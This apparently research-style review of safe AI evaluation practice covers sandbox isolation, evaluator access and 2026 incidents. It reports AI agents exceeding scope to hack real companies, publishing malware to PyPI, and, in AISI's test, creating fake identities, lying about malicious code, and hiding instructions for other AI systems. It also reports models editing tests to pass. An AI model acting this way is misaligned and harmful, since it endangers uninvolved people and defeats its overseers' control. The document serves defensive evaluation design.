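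The damage from theft also depends on what is public or soon will be. OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss, so stealing a specially trained version would have saved a thief the cost of repeating that training. A thief who took a similar version of a closed model would have something unavailable anywhere else.

Outside evaluators create more places from which a model can leak, but they also find problems that developers miss. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they match to the standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

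- **Access Level 1:** Evaluators can query the model and read its outputs and reasoning. They can also use versions without harmlessness training and turn off the filters. They get basic information about the model and at least 20 working days.
- **Access Level 2:** Evaluators can also train the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its choice of words. The developer describes its own evaluation methods in detail.
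- **Access Level 3:** Evaluators can also inspect and change the model's internal calculations and read the developer's full internal reports. They get more than 20 working days.

Evaluators with more access to a model are less likely to miss a dangerous capability. Training the model can bring out behaviour that prompts do not, and extra time lets evaluators fix and repeat tests. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. But more access also increases the risk of misuse. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards for a cyberattack, and leaked training data or ways around the safeguards could help other attackers. With the highest level of access, evaluators might be able to reconstruct the weights.

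Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording what they do. They consider Level 2 feasible today. These measures mainly address leaks and misuse by people, but an agent could still act against outsiders from the evaluator's own sandbox. Even Level 1, the lowest level of access, includes the model with its safeguards off, so evaluators at that level still need a strong argument that an agentic run is safe.

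### The theft of METR's key

In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks by outsiders on its systems. In March, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server that held a METR key, a code that gives access to AI models. A flaw in the researcher's app silently turned off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker stole the key and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of free credits that the model's developer had given METR.

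The theft was harder to notice because METR's evaluations normally use large amounts of text, and tests of unreleased models produce so many spurious errors that staff had got used to them. The credits were free, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. It has since added spending alerts where possible and tightened its rules on using METR keys on outside machines.

The stolen key worked only for public models. METR sorts its data and keys into four categories: published material, access to public models, access to sensitive models, and highly sensitive information such as training methods. Keys for unreleased models and models without production safeguards are in the third category, and this researcher had none. With one of those keys, the thief could have spent three weeks using a model that the public was not supposed to use. Theft of a model's weights would be worse because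 nobody could revoke the thief's access, as METR could with a key.

In May, attackers who may have been seeking access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer, and the database mistakenly included some data from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. METR called both incidents near-misses and now keeps its public services separate from its internal systems.

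An evaluation can belong to more than one kind, for example when a specially trained model also has internet access. The evaluator then has to cover every route to harm that applies.

| Kind of evaluation | Main routes to harm | Depth of safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Dangerous answers or test material leak | Brief: who can see the material and how the evaluator stores it |
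| Fully simulated environment | The agent gets out, or the simulation has an unnoticed connection to real systems | Moderate: evidence that the boundary holds against an agent stronger than expected |
| Limited internet access | The agent misuses a permitted connection | Detailed: a case for each connection |
| Open internet access | The agent attacks or deceives outsiders | Full safety case that assumes the agent may go out of scope |
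| Studies on people | Accidents, manipulation, lasting skills, leaked transcripts | Ethics review, plus a case that covers the public as well as participants |
| Models trained to be more dangerous | Theft of the weights or training method, or misuse by insiders, on top of the risks of the run | Full safety case from training to deletion, with the strongest security |

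## Isolating the test from real systems

The premise that the sandbox holds depends on several controls, each blocking a different escape route. An agent can get past one control even if the others work perfectly, so an evaluator needs evidence for all of them.

### The layers of a sandbox

The innermost layer is often a container, which shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can expose all of it. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, so an agent would have to break the software that runs the virtual machine to escape. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026) describes ordinary containers as too weak for untrusted code written by agents and recommends small virtual machines.

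Agents sometimes attack the isolation layer itself. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* describes an agent at the security startup Armadin that tried to break out of the virtual machine hosting a basic capture-the-flag exercise because it reasoned that the flag might be on the system behind the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation after the summer's incidents, and that it has unreleased models attack its virtual machines so that engineers can fix the weaknesses the models find.

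Network rules, rather than the container or virtual machine, limit what an agent can contact over the network. The safest rules block every outgoing connection except those on an allowlist. Axios reported that in 2019 a misconfigured firewall let a prototype agent built by the security company Horizon3.ai get beyond a co-founder's home network, where it started scanning other systems.

Any service on the allowlist becomes part of the sandbox's boundary. Many sandboxes let agents use a shared service that fetches software packages. If an agent can take over that service, it can reach whatever the service can reach, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Credentials such as passwords and access keys need similar care, because an agent that finds a working one can use everything it gives access to. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to keep the keys for its models outside the sandbox.

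### Three states of isolation

The isolation may be in any of three states when a run begins, but news reports often describe any effect an agent has on an outside system as an "escape".

| State of isolation | What the evaluator has to show | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended, and it holds | The controls can withstand an agent stronger than expected | Anthropic's own sandboxes, where a search of recent runs found no break-outs |
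| Intended, but missing | Someone has switched the controls on and checked them | A contractor's test environments with an internet connection that nobody had noticed |
| Access granted on purpose | The agent cannot do serious harm through the connection | AISI's July exercise |

OpenAI's July evaluation began with working isolation, which its models then broke. In the cases involving the contractor, Irregular, the connection was already open. Irregular told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026), but CyberScoop used that term in its headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

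Misconfigurations and unknown flaws need different remedies, because a stronger virtual machine does not close an open network connection and checking the settings does not reveal an unknown flaw. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Misconfigurations may therefore be a greater risk than sophisticated escapes, at least with the models of 2026.

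### The incidents Anthropic found

Anthropic began searching its evaluation transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, when it saw signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs: four of one evaluation and one each of two others. All six used test environments from Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests models for several large developers and has roughly 45 employees, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

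Each agent had a capture-the-flag challenge. In the prompt, Anthropic told the agent that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were actually connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about the connection.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, a fictional company. A real company's website happened to have the same name, and in all four runs the model attacked that company instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

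In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. The model had no information about this company when it published the package, but it obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

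In the third case, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application using basic techniques. It later concluded that this target was real and stopped.

The earliest of these runs dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the attacks themselves. Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations,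 training and other work, and found nothing else as serious.

All this happened on infrastructure that was isolated from Anthropic's sensitive systems and customer data but lacked the isolation needed to protect everyone else.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that the systems they attacked were simulated, but it has since withdrawn that claim. Its researchers restarted the models partway through the transcripts with different evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking as it became clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had earlier decided that it was on a complete copy of the internet, continued its attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning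 was biased towards finishing the task.

An evaluator therefore can't rely on the agent to notice that isolation is missing and stop. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In August it acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

### Irregular's account and the other developers

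Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the incident with the shared name. The evaluation tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers normally check that a fictional company name doesn't belong to a real company, but this time they missed a little-known web domain. The instructions gave the agent the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in most runs the agent stayed within those addresses.

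Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and describes the later disclosures by other developers as the same issue. But Anthropic described three different scenarios, only one of which involved a clash of names. A better name check might have prevented that incident but not the other two. All three depended on the open connection. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests.

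Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that they were hard to spot among the simulated attacks in a cyber test's logs because they usually came after hundreds of steps. Even a rate that low adds up over a whole testing programme, since 141,006 runs at 1 in 10,000 would contain about 14 incidents.

Other developers used the same contractor. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by its testing partner. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the test as a capture-the-flag evaluation, and questioned Meta's sandboxing and how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson attributed the Meta incident to the issue Anthropic had disclosed.

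OpenAI had a similar case, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a model exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Willison also records Google's confirmation that its Gemini model hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May. In total, models from four developers reached outsiders' systems during tests by one contractor. Each developer had its own safety staff, but all four depended on that contractor's settings to prevent this.

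Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes security executives who thought the failures were preventable. One of them, Robert Costello of Merlin Group, expected frontier AI companies to lead in "designing systems that assume human error".

### Asking a model to escape

Some evaluations test whether the model can escape its sandbox. In an April 2026 test, researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, to do this. It escaped and then took further actions they had not asked for.

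If a test asks an agent to escape its sandbox, leaving is within scope, so the evaluator also has to decide where the agent will end up and when it must stop. Anthropic's later rules for outside evaluators cover both points and make such a test a routine check before a cyber evaluation. The model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Both forms of isolation are essential, because a model that goes further than asked may also ignore an instruction to stop.

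Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* that OpenAI could have asked its agent to look for vulnerabilities in the sandbox before putting it inside. This is a sensible check, but a failed escape is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because the model may not have tried hard or may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Some evaluations consist of thousands of runs, so Anthropic advises evaluators to test the sandbox at length. An evaluator who calls the sandbox safe because the model couldn't break it is making another inability argument.

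### Nested containment and independent verification

The second sandbox is an example of what Lu calls nested containment, in which the outer boundary has independent controls. The space between the inner sandbox and that boundary holds the monitoring, the network controls and the records of the run, all beyond the agent's reach. It can also hold a simulated external system, which lets the evaluators see what an agent does after it gets out of the inner sandbox without putting anyone at risk. The evaluators must stop the run if the agent threatens the outer boundary or if they can no longer monitor it adequately.

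Two boundaries are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each fails in 1 run in 100 and the failures are unrelated, both fail in 1 run in 10,000. But if both depend on the same firewall settings or package service, one fault can open both, and the chance of both failing could be close to 1 in 100.

Lu's second proposal is to have an independent verifier check whether a specified isolation control works in practice. To check a rule that blocks internet access, for example, the verifier examines a separately collected record of network traffic to see whether the rule stopped a test connection. Neither the agents nor the control itself can change the evidence or the criteria for passing. The verifier checks again after any change to the environment that might affect the control.

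A test connection of this kind would probably have exposed the open path in Irregular's environments before any model found it. It would have missed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models used, because it covers only the routes somebody thought to test. Evaluators need both a verifier to catch missing isolation and attempts to break the sandbox to find out how strong the isolation is.

Lu also hopes that organisations with few resources will share evaluation environments and reuse the evidence that the controls work. Sharing could give more organisations good isolation, but Irregular's customers were already sharing an environment, and the error affected all of them. Lu would allow reuse only if each team checks whether the earlier findings still hold in its own setting and tests whatever is different. Anthropic's new rules are stricter and require evaluators to verify the isolation before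 every evaluation.

In November, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published official guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers cyber tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. The guidance advises organisations to first work out how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection. It then advises them to limit permissions, issue short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

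The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic puts more weight on prompts, and thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. It now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A false claim gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated. An instruction still applies when the isolation is missing, but it only works if the model obeys it. A good prompt is therefore a useful extra layer, but it cannot replace the network rule.

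### The dispute over realism

Irregular says some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. According to 杨's report on a Chinese financial news site, *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构*, Lahav argues that evaluators have a duty to find out what models can do, and that this requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat.

Some security experts think the most capable models may need to be tested offline, in fully closed environments, because OpenAI's agents got past standard network restrictions (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). But Federico Charosky, founder of the Scottish security company Quorum Cyber, told 杨 that companies were already testing these models on the internet, deliberately or not, and that the damage had been done.

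Lahav's argument is strongest for skills that depend on live conditions, such as researching a real organisation or coping with changing defences. It is much weaker for breaking into a machine, because an evaluator can build the machine. The incidents at Irregular don't support the argument. Irregular concluded that the break-in at the real company with the shared name revealed little about any model's abilities, because the company's site lacked common protections and most frontier models could have broken in.

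Developers usually keep their most advanced models on their own servers, so an outside evaluator's sandbox can't be completely offline and needs at least a connection to the model. By default, Anthropic allows only that connection.

Simulated services can supply much of the missing realism. An evaluator can build imitation websites, email systems and software registries, and copy the tools an agent needs into the sandbox before the run. Attacks on these imitations harm nobody, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that they are imitations. When Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI incident as a simulation, its newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet. Simulated services are therefore better for measuring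 whether a model can carry out an attack than for predicting whether it would attack a real third party.

A narrow allowlist of real services is far safer than open access. Daily AI in Testing Briefing recommends that services on the list require separate authorisation instead of accepting any request from the sandbox, and that testers plant a fake secret to check whether it can leak through one of them. A service that lets an agent publish files is more dangerous than one that only delivers them, because strangers may download what the agent publishes.

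These two methods should cover most cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its internet controls after its own incident and resumed most evaluation activity about two months later. For tests that still need the live internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. This condition is hard to meet. The PyPI package was online for only about an hour before the registry removed it, and 15 systems ran it in that time.

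## How open-ended goals and unsolvable tasks change the risk

An agent that isn't isolated can reach strangers, and the task it is given is part of why it might attack them. Evaluators usually set an open-ended goal, an instruction that names an outcome but lets the agent choose how to reach it and often when to stop.

### From a blocked route to a stranger's project

Lu's account of testing as a search explains why an agent that makes no progress on the machines built for the exercise tries something else. The intended route may fail because the task is too hard or contains a setup mistake. With internet access, the agent can then extend its search to public websites, software projects and the people who maintain them. Almost none of these are related to the flag, but an agent looking for a connection may find a coincidental one, such as a project whose subject matches the theme of the exercise.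 Once the agent treats the project as part of the exercise, attacking its maintainer looks like the next step.

In the most serious run of AISI's July 2026 incident, the agent searched the internet for keywords related to the scenario and found a software repository that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When they asked the same model about the repository's maintainer, it sometimes cited the match between the repository's theme and the scenario's as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. This reasoning is circular, because the agent had found the repository by searching for that theme.

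Long runs make such a mistake harder to undo. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent periodically replaces its history with a summary (compaction). In this run, the summary used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people. After that, the agent worked from notes in which the guess that these people were simulated appeared as fact.

### Four features of a task

Four features affect how likely an agent is to take this path, and an evaluator can set each of them separately.

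Task instructions vary in how much they restrict the means a model may use. "Retrieve the flag" permits any method that works, whereas "find a flaw in this web server" limits the model to one target. Narrow instructions are safer, but they give the model part of the plan, so the evaluation can't show whether it could plan the whole attack by itself.

An agent that persists on an unsolvable task will either fail or find a method nobody intended, whereas on a solvable task it may find the intended route, which ends the run. Running an unsolvable task adds this risk and also reveals very little about whether the model has the skill the evaluators wanted to measure. Some tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark in OpenAI's July evaluation, were unsolvable.

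The evaluator can state the scope or, as Anthropic did in its incidents, leave the agent to infer it. AISI's prompt listed networks that were in and out of scope but, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, did not cover use of the public internet or social engineering (manipulating people to get access).

Lastly, the agent may have no permitted way to give up. AISI's system prompt advised agents "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" and told them not to submit guesses. It explained how to submit a flag but not how to report that no permitted route remained. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The runs in those incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so the agents had plenty of time to look for other routes.

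### The AI Security Institute incident

AISI used the 122 runs to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran Claude Mythos 5 in 43 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, and five other models in the remaining 44. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. AISI identified none by the other models.

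Most of the actions came from one attempt, lasting about 34 hours, by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which would have put the project's users at risk. The agent researched the maintainers and created fake identities to press for approval. When a GitHub user warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware, the agent denied it and later swapped in a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent also used another account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code.

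The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It hid instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them.

In the fourth behaviour, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with any agent working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents under test found and used these. The runs were therefore not independent, and the ten affected runs may not represent ten separate decisions to leave scope.

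A human maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs, and GitHub helped remove what the agents had left. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer and the member of the public had no part in the evaluation, so AISI could not have counted on them when it decided to run the evaluation.

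AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and it has since been sharing the transcripts with METR. METR had not published any findings by early December 2026.

### Weighing the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tracing such events through a chain of causes. Training and design choices predispose an agent to an incident, its inputs and surroundings trigger the incident, and the agent makes errors in understanding or deciding. AISI's incident had all three kinds of cause.

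The clearest fault in the agent's inputs was a configuration error that, according to Chaos Labs, marked the intended entry point as out of scope in a number of runs. Under those instructions, the agent had no permitted way in. AISI sees good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But the error can't explain every case, because some agents left scope even when they had a valid route.

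The large difference between models suggests that training or ability mattered as well as the missing instructions and the open internet connection. Nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) went out of scope, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%) and none of 44 for the other models. However, a weaker model may not have got far enough to harm anyone, and later agents had a head start from the accounts that earlier ones had left. AISI was comparing cyber ranges and didn't vary one cause at a time, so the incident alone can't show how much each contributed.

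### What the agents believed about their targets

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. At one point the agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it kept treating the developers as part of the scenario. The beliefs are compatible, since an exercise could use planted accounts on a real website.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much the belief mattered. They took the agent's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some trials, Mythos 5 resumed the task from the edited summary, with a simulator producing the responses so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked it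 about its situation.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 clarifications in place it continued the attack in all 25 trials. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The gap between models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap.

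The researchers also catalogued 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all those they observed from the model favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Two common ones were that the exercise must have a reliable, authorised way in, so the maintainer must be it, and that the other routes looked blocked. If evaluators have blocked the intended route by mistake, this reasoning leads an agent to treat a real person outside the exercise as its way in.

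Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this, since a second model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen and found that the new evidence pointed towards a real maintainer in 18 of 25 trials. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the PyPI run without the context. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to read the results as signs of a real system.

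Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from the models' own statements, which may not reflect how the models reach decisions, and from simulations, which a model might recognise. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a simulation in only 9% of the trials they checked, so recognition probably doesn't explain the result.

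Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company with the shared name was real but assumed that the attack was authorised. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

If an agent mistakes real people for simulated ones, any realistic exercise could lead to the same error, because evaluators work hard to make simulations look real. Clearer information might then prevent an attack. If the agent knows the people are real, or doesn't care whether they are, only a technical control will help. The maintainer is equally exposed in both cases. Evaluators can't tell beforehand which kind of agent they have, so an argument that a run is safe shouldn't depend on what the agent will believe.

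A model's behaviour can be harmful even if the model says it is in a simulation. Models also say this outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called its surroundings simulated.

### Experiments on impossible tasks

Researchers have also made tasks impossible on purpose. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) started with two established sets of programming problems. LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench uses bugs from real software with many files. Each problem comes with tests that check the answer. The researchers altered these tests to contradict the written specification, for example by expecting a function to return 3 where the specification required 2. They told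 the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

GPT-5 cheated to pass the tests on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had been made unsolvable by changing a single expected value, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests after being told not to. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the expected answer.

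The researchers then varied the wording of the prompt and whether the agent could stop. The table gives results for tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
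| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On SWE-bench, where agents at first had to complete a fixed number of turns, a similar instruction had little effect until the researchers added a signal that ended the run. An agent may need a way to stop as well as permission to do so. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it isn't a general solution.

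When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure, the average cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%, while the success rate on the ordinary versions rose from 80% to 83%. This fits the idea that agents turn to forbidden methods after permitted ones fail.

Cheating on a programming test harms no outsider, so these rates may not hold for cyber evaluations. Two later experiments more closely resemble those evaluations. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

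AISI's follow-up used 100 simulated scenarios. Each named an in-scope target and began by giving the agent a summary of its failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did.

A low rate doesn't always mean restraint. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable successor might overcome. The newer Anthropic models usually cited scope or harm, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

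These experiments show that agents often break limits when permitted methods fail. They give less evidence of how much of the danger comes from that failure, because neither ImpossibleBench nor AISI's scenarios measured rule-breaking on matching tasks that an agent could easily finish honestly. Using these rates to forecast rule-breaking across a whole set of runs also requires assumptions about compute and the number of attempts.

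### Designing a task that an agent can fail safely

Evaluators can start by checking that the task is solvable. Zhong and colleagues ran known correct solutions through their altered SWE-bench tests to make sure the solutions failed. An evaluator can do the reverse and check that a known solution works from the agent's starting point while obeying every restriction in the prompt. In AISI's exercise, this check should have exposed the entry point that the prompt wrongly ruled out. AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

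Checking that tasks are solvable takes little effort compared with the damage it can prevent, but it only rules out tasks that are impossible by accident. A solvable task may still be far too hard for the model, and the agent then fails repeatedly, as it would on an impossible one. Evaluators can't avoid such tasks entirely, because they need them to find the limit of a model's ability.

Stating the scope helps in those cases. A list of forbidden systems can't name every outsider, and in a few answers Mythos 5 cited the exclusion list as a sign that the maintainer was not a real outsider. It is safer to list what the agent may interact with and rule out everything else, including contact with people. AISI's replay also supports Anthropic's advice to phrase limits as instructions. The 16 clarifications included a note that the maintainers fell outside the authorised targets, and Mythos 5 attacked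 anyway. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack the maintainers, it stopped in 22 of 25 trials. The instruction appeared in the agent's notes and might have worked better in the evaluators' own prompt, but three failures in 25 is far too many for a run with access to real people.

Agents also need an acceptable way to fail. An evaluator can give the agent a tool for ending the run and reporting that no permitted route remains, state in the prompt that such a report is a valid result, and refuse to count a flag captured out of scope. If the model isn't learning from its score, however, only the prompt and the tools can influence its behavior during the evaluation. Reinforcing honest reports of failure is the developer's job during training.

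There is less evidence about the role of training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training favoured reasoning that let the model finish tasks, whether or not the conclusions were true, but they had no access to the training details. Anthropic had access and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. Such reasoning did not become more common over the training runs it examined, although adding more alignment training reduced it. An outside evaluator can't change how the model was trained, so it has to plan for the model it receives.

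### Whether instructions to behave spoil the test

An evaluator might object that these remedies hide how a model would behave without them. Criminals don't tell their agents to leave strangers alone, and a model that behaves well only when instructed to may behave badly when a user forgets the instruction.

The objection conflates two things an evaluator might want to know. One is whether the model can carry out an attack. A clear scope doesn't have to make the model worse at attacking the machines inside it, and Zhong and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between their loose and strict prompts on the ordinary LiveCodeBench problems. If deceiving people is part of the skill under test, evaluators can create simulated people and put them in scope. An agent with the option to give up may abandon a task it could have completed, though this effect was small in ImpossibleBench.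 Evaluators can limit the problem by recording such runs separately from failed attempts, so that nobody mistakes giving up for inability.

To test what a model does when nobody has told it where to stop, the evaluator should leave that instruction out. The test should run in a closed simulation, as Anthropic's and AISI's did after the incidents. Anthropic has since added a capture-the-flag task with no in-scope solution to its pre-release tests. A model may still recognise that it is in a simulation. Using the live internet would avoid part of that problem, but it would expose strangers to the risk of the experiment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

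Stating the limits can also make a result more informative. If an agent attacks a third party under a vague prompt, evaluators may struggle to determine whether it misunderstood the task. Mythos 5 attacked three times after being explicitly told not to, which is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

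## How compute budgets change the risk

An evaluator can't forecast how often agents will leave scope across a set of runs without knowing how much compute they will get. Evaluators usually measure compute in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token budget is the most a model may use in one run. Evaluators can increase compute by allowing longer runs, launching more of them, or letting more agents work together. Each can raise scores, but it can also make harm to outsiders more likely.

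### Longer runs

Until late 2025, a bigger token budget rarely changed an agent's score on a cyber evaluation. Agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so they mostly wasted the extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

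The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The same gain takes 2 million extra tokens when the budget starts at 2 million and 50 million extra when it starts at 50 million.

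AISI has used budgets of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no successes.

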